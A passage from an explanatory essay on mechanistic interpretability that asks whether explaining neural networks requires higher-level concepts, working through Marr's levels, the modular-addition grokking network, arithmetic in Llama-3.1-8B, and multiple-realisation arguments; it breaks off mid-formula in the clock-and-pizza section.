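# Do explanations of neural networks need concepts beyond their hardware and components?

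## What is being asked: hardware, components and levels of description

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many simple units through numerical weights. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks with billions or trillions of weights. A training program sets these weights automatically. It starts with random values, gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the network can translate, write programs and answer questions. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain how networks do these things.

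Researchers have better access to a neural network than any biologist has to a cell. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) notes that they have every weight, the full formal specification and the exact output for any input, and that they can change any quantity inside the network and rerun the experiment identically. Understanding nevertheless "remains elusive", according to the paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) compares the available data to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and concludes that the data still do not provide an explanation. The complaint is still current. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September 2026 that every frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, now has a team working to find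 out what its own AI is doing.

Anyone who has a model's weights can find out how it will respond to a new prompt by running it. Quanta Magazine's article also suggests that the numbers are no good for predicting such responses, which is wrong if taken literally. But the numbers don't supply an answer for all the prompts that nobody has run, or a reason why one kind of prompt leads to one kind of answer. Explanations in terms of features, algorithms, representations or beliefs are supposed to fill that gap. The dispute is over whether they add anything that the weights and the arithmetic could not have supplied.

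### The parts of a network

A neuron in such a network is a small calculation. It takes some numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function $\phi$:

$$a = \phi(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The output $a$ is the neuron's activation. Weights are fixed after training, while activations vary with the input. A layer is a group of these calculations, run in parallel, whose results feed into later ones.

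Current language models use a design called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in a way that many interpretability researchers have adopted. The model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list is the starting value of a running total, called the residual stream, which the model keeps for each position in the text. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the original list plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Each list has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

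Two kinds of calculation alternate along the way. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") contain ordinary neurons and work on each position separately. Attention layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions. If $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, what a head adds at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ sets how much position $i$ draws from position $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ set what gets carried across and in what form it arrives. Where a head looks and what it copies are thus separate matters.

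This inventory depends partly on how the network is written down. In the original description of the transformer, each attention layer stacks the outputs of all its heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a set of independent heads, each adding its own contribution. The stacked version runs faster, but the separated one is easier to think about. They also point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the network's behavior unchanged. The 500th number in the stream is therefore precisely specified but need not mean anything in particular. Even someone who wants to talk only about components has to choose among equivalent descriptions, though all of them stay within the vocabulary of the specification.

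### Hardware, specification and what training adds

The hardware is the physical chips and the arithmetic they perform. Moving a network from one manufacturer's chips to another's changes the hardware but not the weights and layers, apart from some rounding. The components are the parts named in the network's specification: weights, neurons, heads and layers. Before training starts, engineers decide how many of each the network will have.

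Training also produces structure that no engineer decided on. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, likens developers to gardeners. Developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as gardeners pick the species and put up the trellis. The mechanisms inside the model grow from these choices, and developers understand those mechanisms poorly.

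An untrained network with random weights has exactly the same components as the finished model, but it produces gibberish. A list of components therefore can't explain what the finished model does. The explanation has to come from the particular values of the weights and how they fit together. This isn't an argument against reductionism, since those values are themselves facts about components, but it does mean that the claim that we know all the parts is weaker than it seems.

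The main experimental tool for studying the acquired structure is intervention, which means setting an internal quantity to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream. Researchers can edit weights, which changes the model persistently, or edit activations during a single run. They can also record activations while the model processes one prompt and insert them while it processes another, a technique that has helped them find where a model stores certain facts.

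OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a clear example. The researchers trained small language models with the vast majority of weights forced to zero, then looked for the circuit, or part of the model, that closes a string of Python code with the right quotation mark, single or double. The circuit uses five channels of the residual stream, two neurons in the first layer, and one query-key channel and one value channel of attention in layer 10. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything outside the circuit, but it failed when they deleted the few connections inside it.

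Results in ordinary models are often messier. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers with strong evidence that one part of a model stores a concept have sometimes changed the model's knowledge of that concept by altering a different part. They have also switched off a component and found that others changed their behaviour and took over its function. An intervention can show that a quantity makes a difference in the conditions tested without showing what the quantity is for or that the computation happens only there.

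### Two kinds of level

Levels of composition order things by what contains what. A head is part of a layer, which is part of a network. Levels of abstraction are descriptions of the same thing in different terms. Either kind of level can change without the other. For example, we can describe a single neuron abstractly, as a detector of quotation marks, or an entire network concretely, as a long list of multiplications.

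Writers on interpretability do not always distinguish the need to study many components at once from the need for a different vocabulary. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who want the field to borrow methods from neuroscience, give two examples about birds. To understand flight, one should start with aerodynamics rather than the material of feathers. To understand flocking, one should study the group rather than the individual bird. Since a flock is made of birds, the second example mostly shows that one may have to look at many parts at once. The flight example shows that one may need a different vocabulary, and only that kind of need bears on whether explanations of networks require concepts beyond their components.

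The flight example comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. His book *Vision* (1982) contains the best-known scheme of levels of abstraction, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The top level concerns what the machine computes and why. The cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what people expect from a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately gives the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr calls it a theorem that these four rules define addition, which is slightly too strong, because taking the cube root of the sum of the cubes also obeys all four. That method would charge about $4.50 for a $3 item and a $4 item together. One more rule is needed, for example that $n$ one-cent items cost $n$ cents. Anyone can find and repair this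 gap without opening a cash register, which rather supports Marr's view that the top level has questions of its own.

The middle level concerns representation and algorithm. A cash register can hold prices as decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine. With Roman numerals it would need a different procedure. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may carry out the same procedure as the transistors in the cash register. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that plays tic-tac-toe by a standard unbeatable algorithm.

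Marr held that the three levels constrain one another only loosely, and that some facts need explaining at only one or two of them. For example, the eye's physical mechanism largely explains the after-image people see after looking at a light bulb. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Marr thought that some neural circuit with two stable states must be involved, but that few people would accept an explanation that never mentioned the two three-dimensional shapes the drawing could depict.

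Applying the scheme to neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi put matrix multiplication and the chips that carry it out at the bottom level, where they say we formally know essentially everything there is to know. The difficulty lies at the levels above. Davies and Khakzar (2024) observe in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that one can always fill in the middle level trivially, by calling the lists of activations "the representations" and the complete run from input to output "the algorithm". That description is accurate but uninformative. An engineer chose the cash register's algorithm and could write it down, but a trained network's algorithm has to be discovered, and there may be no tidy one to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics.

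He and colleagues give a less trivial example of the levels, using a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. At the top level, the model can complete sentences grammatically. At the middle level, it locates the subject, identifies whether it is singular or plural, and then finds the matching verb form. At the bottom level, a certain set of neurons encodes the number of the subject. Even this bottom-level description uses the phrase "the number of the subject", which no specification of a network contains. Marr's levels sort the questions one can ask about a system, but an answer at the implementation level may still refer to more than components.

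### New units and new concepts

An explanation can go beyond the specification by using new units, which are parts that the specification doesn't list, such as a particular weighted combination of several hundred neurons. It can also keep the listed parts and describe what they do or stand for, using new concepts that nobody could read off the specification.

The model's specification lists attention heads, but "induction head" is a new concept that is not in it. Elhage and colleagues gave the name to heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it, and they found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. In Davies and Khakzar's terms, "induction" belongs to algorithmic interpretation because it names an operation, while "plural subject" belongs to semantic interpretation because it names something represented.

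Researchers began using new units because single neurons were often hard to interpret. Amodei recalls that Anthropic's researchers found some neurons in language models that made sense on their own, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. Combinations of neurons, which researchers call features, made more sense. One corresponded to "genres of music that express discontent". Another corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that the variables that matter in a network's computation are usually neither neurons nor weights, and that researchers have to posit them and then look for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

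The bridge example involves both a new unit, the weighted combination of neurons, and a new concept, "Golden Gate Bridge", and the two are easy to confuse. A researcher could write the combination down as a list of coefficients, and amplify it, without any idea what it stood for. A reductionist, someone who holds that an account in lower-level terms can replace the higher-level one, can easily accept the new unit, since a weighted sum of neurons is still arithmetic on neurons. The concept is harder for a reductionist to accept, because nothing in the coefficients refers to a bridge. To justify the label, a researcher has to look at which texts activate the combination and what the model then writes. So evidence that neurons are the wrong units, however strong, does not show that explanations need new concepts.

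OpenAI's explanation of its quotation-mark circuit needs hardly any new units, because training with few connections made ordinary neurons and channels usable as units. But the researchers still use the concept of a quotation mark when they describe one channel as detecting any quotation mark and another as telling single from double. A reductionist could fairly reply that quotation marks are tokens, that the specification includes the list of tokens, and that "quotation mark" may just abbreviate a few entries on that list. This seems roughly right for quotation marks, but it is much harder to see what short list of tokens "capital city" or "discontent" would abbreviate.

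### Three strengths of the claim

Someone who says that networks call for higher-level concepts may mean one of three things.

The weakest claim is that concepts beyond hardware and components are useful to limited minds. No human can survey a billion weights, so people need summaries. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it is compatible with reductionism, because a being with enough memory and patience could do without the summaries.

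A stronger claim is that explanation itself requires concepts beyond hardware and components, so that even a being able to work out every possible case would be missing something without them. Marr took this position on vision. He argued that tracing the wiring of certain cells in the retina can show how they behave, but that explaining why each responds to a circular patch of the image requires some mathematics of filtering, which is not in the wiring. A reductionist can answer that such a being would already have all the patterns these concepts describe, and that "explanation" is just our word for the form in which creatures like us can understand them. The two sides disagree about whether an explanation is relative to the abilities of whoever receives it or is a fact about which differences matter to an outcome.

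The strongest claim is that higher-level concepts refer to something beyond the parts, with causal powers that do not follow from them (philosophers call this strong emergence). Marr asked only that the description of a gas by its temperature and pressure be consistent, in principle, with the description by its particles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise say that a network's properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts, which means that the higher level cannot differ unless the lower level does. They also mention emergent phenomena that are "not apparent" from those facts alone, but this concerns what analysis reveals and is compatible with either of the weaker claims. The objection to the strongest claim is unusually clear for neural networks. Once the weights, the input and any random draws are fixed, the arithmetic determines the output, so an additional cause could not change it.

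The question is therefore whether explanation requires higher-level concepts or is only faster with them, and the answer matters in practice. Axios reports that Google DeepMind wants its interpretability tools to find discrepancies between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state. Nobody can state that aim in terms of weights and layers. If higher-level concepts are only a convenience, a sufficiently thorough analysis of the components could still find those discrepancies and describe them in other terms. But if explanation requires the concepts, an auditor could have that entire analysis and still not know whether the model's account of its reasoning was true.

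## One small network described at four levels

A classic example in interpretability is a network that can do only one kind of sum. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to take two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by 113, written $a+b \bmod 113$. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, so the answer is 17.

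The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 1,400 passes through the training data, it had memorised these pairs but did badly on the others, and thousands more passes brought no visible improvement. At around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

A network that has seen less than a third of an addition table and can fill in the rest must have learned some method. We can describe the network as arithmetic on a chip, as weights and neurons, as an algorithm that works on angles, or as the function $a+b \bmod 113$. All four descriptions are true, but they are useful for predicting different things.

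### Chip arithmetic

A chip that runs the network multiplies and adds floating-point numbers, which it stores with a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number much smaller than one eight-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. After training, the right answer's score is so far ahead of the others that this rounding could not plausibly change the result.

Rounding can matter a great deal during training. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained a different small network on the same sums without weight decay, a standard technique that steadily shrinks the weights. The training program measures error by comparing the exponential of the right answer's score with the total of the exponentials for all 113 answers. When the right answer is far enough ahead, rounding drops the other 112 terms from the total, the computed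 error becomes exactly zero, and training on that pair no longer strengthens the right answer. The network stopped improving on unseen pairs when this began to happen, which was earlier with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones. When the researchers replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, the network learned to generalise even in a setting where it had previously stayed at chance.

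So two training runs that differ only in their number format can end with different abilities, and nobody could predict that from the algorithm or the function. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes a similar "precision cliff" in one-layer transformers, including on addition modulo 113. The finding also corrects the 2023 paper, in which Nanda and colleagues concluded that grokking requires weight decay or some other restraint on the network because they had never seen it happen without one.

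### Weights and neurons

The network receives three tokens: $a$, $b$ and an equals sign. It looks up a list of 128 values for each number in a table of weights called the embedding, and this list starts the residual stream at that number's position. Four attention heads carry information from the two numbers to the equals sign. There, 512 neurons process it, and a final matrix turns the result into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest score. The network has about 227,000 weights.

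If $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_=$ are the streams at the three positions, and we ignore the tiny amount of attention that the equals sign pays to itself, the whole calculation is

$$x = x_= + \sum_{h=1}^{4} W_O^h W_V^h\,(A_a^h x_a + A_b^h x_b)$$

$$n = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}\,x + b_{in}), \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\,(x + W_{out}\,n)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With these equations and the weights, anyone can calculate the scores for any pair to many decimal places, including irregularities that a tidier description would miss. It takes a few hundred thousand multiplications per pair, which is nothing for a computer. But no circle, angle or frequency appears anywhere in the equations.

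### An algorithm that works on angles

Each hour on a clock face takes up 30°, so we can work out 9 + 7 mod 12 by adding angles. The 9 is at 270° and the 7 is at 210°, which add up to 480°. Subtracting a full turn of 360°, which is the same as subtracting 12 hours, leaves 120°, or 4 o'clock.

The network's version of this uses coordinates rather than degrees. Each angle becomes a cosine and a sine: 0 and −1 for the 9, and about −0.87 and −0.5 for the 7. School trigonometry then gives the coordinates of the combined angle:

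$$\cos(270°+210°) = 0 \times (-0.87) - (-1)\times(-0.5) = -0.5$$

$$\sin(270°+210°) = (-1)\times(-0.87) + 0 \times (-0.5) = 0.87$$

These are the coordinates of 120°. The answer is picked by giving each hour $c$ a score of $\cos(120° - 30°c)$, the cosine of its angular distance from 120°. The score is 1 for 4 o'clock, 0.87 for 3 and 5 o'clock, and −1 for 10 o'clock on the opposite side.

The trained network does this on a clock with 113 hours, and on several such clocks at once. On a clock of frequency $k$, each step forward turns the hand by $k/113$ of a full circle, so the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ in radians. The algorithm has four steps:

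1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$ for a few values of $k$.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the coordinates of the sum, by the same two rules as on the clock face. If $\theta$ is the angle of $a$ and $\psi$ the angle of $b$, so that $\theta+\psi = w_k(a+b)$, the rules are
$$\cos(\theta+\psi) = \cos\theta\cos\psi - \sin\theta\sin\psi$$
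$$\sin(\theta+\psi) = \cos\theta\sin\psi + \sin\theta\cos\psi$$
3. For every candidate answer $c$, the output matrices compute
$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$
4. The same matrices add up the results over the different frequencies, each with its own strength $\alpha_k$:
$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Each of these cosines reaches 1 only at the right answer, so one clock would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency 14, eight steps bring the hand almost exactly back to where it started, so an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990. If the five frequencies in this network all counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

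### Evidence for the algorithm

Nobody built this procedure into the network, so Nanda and colleagues had to show that it was there. They analyzed the embedding with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present in significant amounts, and later parts of the network made real use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

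The same five frequencies appeared on the output side. The matrix that converts the activity of the 512 neurons into the 113 scores is almost entirely made up of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's size. The sine or cosine of $w_k(a+b)$ explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in activity along each direction. Across all 1.4 million combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$, a sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity.

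Good fits like these show that the waves are present, but not that the network uses them. To test that, the researchers removed parts of the network's scores and activity. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss, the measure of error used in training, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they kept only the ten directions in the neurons' activity, the loss halved, from about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. When they erased only those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

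The rise to 5.27 is much stronger evidence than the halving. The loss was already so close to zero that halving it would not show up in the network's answers, and the change mainly suggests that whatever lies outside the ten directions is leftover noise. Someone with only the weights could have predicted the rise by simulating the deletion, but we know from the algorithm which ten directions are worth deleting, out of infinitely many possible choices in a 512-dimensional space.

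Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, learned the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that networks trained with other learning rules on addition modulo 31 also rely on a small set of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the account to multiplication, which becomes addition of exponents when the nonzero numbers are written as powers of some fixed number.

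The 2023 explanation had a hole in the middle, however. As Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out, it described what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons get from one to the other. ReLU only cuts off negative numbers, and it isn't obvious how to get products of sines and cosines out of that. They answered the question for a closely related network, which adds modulo 59, has fixed attention and uses a variant of the algorithm. Each neuron responds to a wave with its own shift $\phi$ and passes its result on with twice that shift. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral, just as adding up thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve:

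$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the cosine that the algorithm needs. The result also held in another 150 networks. This is at least one worked-out case of plain neurons producing the trigonometry, though the original network's attention varies with the input, so that network may not do precisely the same thing.

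### What happened during training

Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues explain the sudden jump in accuracy. They took saved copies of the network from earlier in training and measured how well each did using only the five frequencies the final network relies on, and how well it did on the training pairs without those frequencies.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its ordinary performance stayed flat on both seen and unseen pairs. But over the same period, a version of the network restricted to the five frequencies improved, and removing those frequencies hurt performance on the training pairs more and more. The network was gradually shifting to the algorithm while its memorised answers were still in place. Performance on unseen pairs rose sharply only between 9,400 and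 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

Anyone who described the network only by the function it computes would have seen nothing happen for 8,000 passes. The weights were changing, but a list of those changes doesn't show which ones are progress. The researchers could track the progress only in hindsight, because they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to follow. They also said they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of such progress measures, and notes that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

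### The function, and where "frequency" comes from

The function $a+b \bmod 113$ is the shortest description and in some ways the most powerful. It gives the right answer for every pair without reference to weights, and it applies equally to a pocket calculator or a network with quite different frequencies. It also defines what counts as a mistake. The network follows its equations just as closely at 5,000 passes as at 14,000, and we can say that it is wrong about most unseen pairs at 5,000 only by comparing its answers with the function. But we can't use the function to explain how the network works at either stage or to predict which changes would break it.

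"Frequency" belongs to the algorithm and appears nowhere in the specification. It also depends on how the inputs are labeled, so it isn't quite a fact about the weights alone. The specification has 113 input slots in no numerical order, so the slot for 7 is no closer to the slot for 8 than to the slot for 90. To run a Fourier transform, the researchers had to put the slots in counting order, which they knew from the task. Changing the labels can also change the value of a frequency. If we rename every number $a$ as $14a \bmod 113$, the same weights still add correctly under the new names, but the wave that had frequency 14 now has frequency 1.

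A reductionist can reply that the circles are there whatever we call the numbers, and that a patient enough analyst could find them in the weights and use them to recover the order of the numbers. This seems right, but the analyst would then be describing the network in terms of circles and angles, which is the algorithm's vocabulary. It is harder to settle here than in a larger network whether that vocabulary is necessary or just a good summary, because this network is small enough for a computer to run it on every possible input.

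Yip and colleagues don't count such an exhaustive run as understanding. They judge an explanation by how much checking it saves, and their integral lets them bound the neurons' errors without trying every pair. This standard is clear, but it measures only saved work, so a reductionist who accepts that higher-level descriptions are useful to limited minds can accept it too.

### Addition in language models

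Networks that learn from ordinary text also use circles to represent numbers. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three mid-sized language models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on 10,000 sums covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They concluded that the models represent numbers as helices, spirals that combine several frequencies, and add them with a clock-like algorithm.

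Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. Its representations of the months form a circle, but it doesn't get the answer by going halfway round a 12-month clock. Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, explains in a May 2026 post, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, that the model does this addition on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12. For 6 + 8, the results are 0 on the first circle, 4 on the second and 4 on the third, which helps to identify 14.

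The best evidence comes from copying activity between prompts. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the model's internal state that carries the result in the August question and inserted it while the model was working on an ordinary sum. The model tended to answer 14, and never answered with a month. Activity copied from questions whose answer was March produced different numbers depending on whether the sum was 3 or 15. Even when the model had got a month question wrong, as with "twenty months after October", the copied activity produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of the trials. So the explanation depends on a number that is in neither the question nor the answer and that nobody could have inferred from a table of correct replies.

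The researchers traced much of the computation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer instead cut it only to 86%. The model used the same 28 neurons for problems involving months, weekdays and hours.

This account also fits the model's mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of those where the answer fell in the next year. If the model worked like a 12-month clock, passing December would be no harder than passing June. Adding first and converting afterwards introduces an extra step that can go wrong.

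The explanation is incomplete. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model gets from 14 to February, and they studied only one model. To steer its answers by moving the internal sum around the circles, they had to make the signal ten times its normal strength, which suggests that other parts of the model also affect the answer. Their work also shows that an algorithm found in a small network may not carry over to a large one. The months form a circle, and the 2023 network used a circle for addition, but the larger model does not use the circle of months to add.

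*The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined longer sums, of 10 to 12 digits, in models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families. It found that mistakes cluster where a digit is close to carrying over. A model of noisy rounding at those points fitted the error rates fairly well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.7.

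## The same function in different components

A pocket calculator, the small network that adds modulo 113, and Llama-3.1-8B can all add 6 and 8. The two networks share no weights, and the calculator has none. When different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level state or function, philosophers call it multiple realisation. Since the late 1960s, it has been the basis of the best-known argument against reduction, which is that an account of any one arrangement seems to leave out what they all have in common.

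### Pain, money and long lists

The philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced the argument in 1967, against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Jaegwon Kim (1992) quotes his challenge in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*. For the theory to be true of pain, there must be a physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that could not occur in the brain of any creature unable to feel pain. Putnam thought there was almost certainly no such state, because these brains differ so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* points out that a single counterexample would be enough to refute the theory, since it covered all mental states.

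The rival view, functionalism, defines a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to crying out, nursing the wound and wanting relief. Neurons can play that role, and perhaps silicon could too.

Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science other than basic physics. Suppose economics has a law that situations of kind $S_1$ bring about situations of kind $S_2$. To reduce it to physics, in the sense Fodor was attacking, we need physical kinds $P_1$ and $P_2$ such that

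$$S_1 \leftrightarrow P_1, \qquad S_2 \leftrightarrow P_2, \qquad P_1 \rightarrow P_2$$

and all three statements have to be laws of nature.

Fodor's example was Gresham's law. When two kinds of money have the same face value but different intrinsic values, people hoard the more valuable kind until only the other circulates. The law covers all monetary exchanges, whether they involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or signing a cheque. The physical equivalent of "monetary exchange" would have to be a long list joined by "or", which Fodor called "wildly disjunctive". He accepted that every exchange is a physical event, and even that an immortal physicist could complete the list once history was over. But the list would still leave out exchanges that could have happened and didn't, and a law has to cover those too.

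Fodor also thought that such lists don't belong in laws. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat. It follows that sunlight on green plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat, but nobody would call that a third law. He admitted that one could reject this reasoning, though doing so has drawbacks, and that reductionism might have turned out to be true. He doubted that it had, partly because, if computers can have a psychology at all, people can build psychologically equivalent ones out of practically anything.

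### Reordering the neurons

Neural networks provide multiple realisation in absurd quantities. In the modular addition network, the 512 neurons contribute to the output through a sum,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{512} v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron $i$ and $b_i$ is its constant. The order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. If we swap neuron 3 with neuron 400, along with all their weights, the weight file changes but every score stays the same, apart from rounding. There are $512!$ possible orders, or about $10^{1166}$. Reordering the four attention heads multiplies this by another 24.

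Neurons can also change scale. For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so we can double a neuron's incoming weights and constant, halve its outgoing weights, and get the same output. This works with any positive number, separately for each neuron, so the number of equivalent settings is infinite. Weight decay narrows the choice. In its simplest form it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which for a rescaled neuron is

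$$c^2\left(|u_i|^2 + b_i^2\right) + \frac{|v_i|^2}{c^2}$$

and this is smallest when the two terms are equal. But the penalty is the same for every order of the neurons, so weight decay doesn't favour any of the $10^{1166}$.

A description that says what neuron 3 does, what neuron 4 does, and so on would need a list of $10^{1166}$ entries to cover all the equivalent networks, far more than Fodor's list of monetary exchanges. But the entries are closely related, since a line of algebra produces all the others from any one of them. A reductionist doesn't need the list, because they can say "some neuron has these weights" instead of "neuron 3 has these weights". That statement covers every order of the neurons and uses only terms from the specification.

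The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro would not count this as multiple realisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a paper he published in 2000 considers two corkscrews that differ only in colour, or only in that one is steel and the other aluminium. These differences don't affect how the corkscrews remove corks, so he concluded that the two are not different realisations of a corkscrew. Reordered and rescaled neurons fail the same test. The enormous number of variants shows only that the numbering is arbitrary. But because neuron 3 in one training run has no particular relation to neuron 3 in another, anyone comparing the two networks has to match up their neurons first.

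In a related complaint, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that supporters of multiple realisation describe mental states coarsely enough for a human and an octopus to share one, but describe brain states so finely that any small difference makes a different state. When both descriptions are equally coarse, they said, the same mental state does correspond to the same brain state across species. Neuroscientists rely on this when they study the visual system of macaques to learn about human vision. Comparing "adds modulo 113" with "neuron 3" has the same fault in an extreme form, because it matches a coarse description of a function with a very fine description of a component.

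The frequencies are a more serious case, since they varied between the networks Nanda and colleagues trained. No reordering or rescaling turns a network that uses one set of frequencies into one that uses another. If a network can use any three, four or five of the 56 frequencies, there are about 4.2 million possible sets.

The choice of frequencies also affects how high particular wrong answers score. If all frequencies count equally, an answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4 out of 5 in the original network, but about −0.2 out of 4 in the one that uses 2, 9, 19 and 31. I would compare the networks to two corkscrews with differently spaced threads. They share a mechanism, but the spacing matters more to the job than a difference in colour would.

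### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task. Zhong and colleagues (2023) showed this for modular addition in *The Clock and the Pizza*. The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found, multiplies sines and cosines to get the coordinates of the combined angle. The pizza algorithm starts by adding the coordinates of the two numbers.

To see why this could work, take 9 + 7 on a 12-hour clock face again. The point halfway between the 9, at 270°, and the 7, at 210°, lies in the direction of 240°. Doubling that angle gives 480°, or 4 o'clock, as before. In general, if the two numbers are at angles $\theta$ and $\psi$, then

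$$\cos\theta + \cos\psi = 2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\theta-\psi}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\theta+\psi}{2}\right)$$

$$\sin\theta + \sin\psi = 2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\theta-\psi}{2}\right)\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\theta+\psi}{2}\right)$$

so the sum of the coordinates contains half of the combined angle. The neurons can then do the doubling. The integral that Yip and colleagues worked out does exactly this: its neurons respond to half of $w_k(a+b)$, and what comes out is a cosine of the full angle. The method is well suited to a network with fixed attention, like theirs, because fixed attention can only hand the neurons a weighted sum of the two inputs.

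The catch is the factor in front, $2\cos\left(\frac{\theta-\psi}{2}\right)$, which shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. The 9 and the 3 are on opposite sides of the clock face, so their coordinates cancel out. The halfway point is the centre of the clock, which lies in no direction at all, and a pizza network with only this clock could not work out 9 + 3. If we carry the factor through the integral, the score for a candidate answer $c$ is the same as the clock's except for an extra factor at each frequency:

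$$\text{pizza:}\quad \sum_k \alpha_k \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

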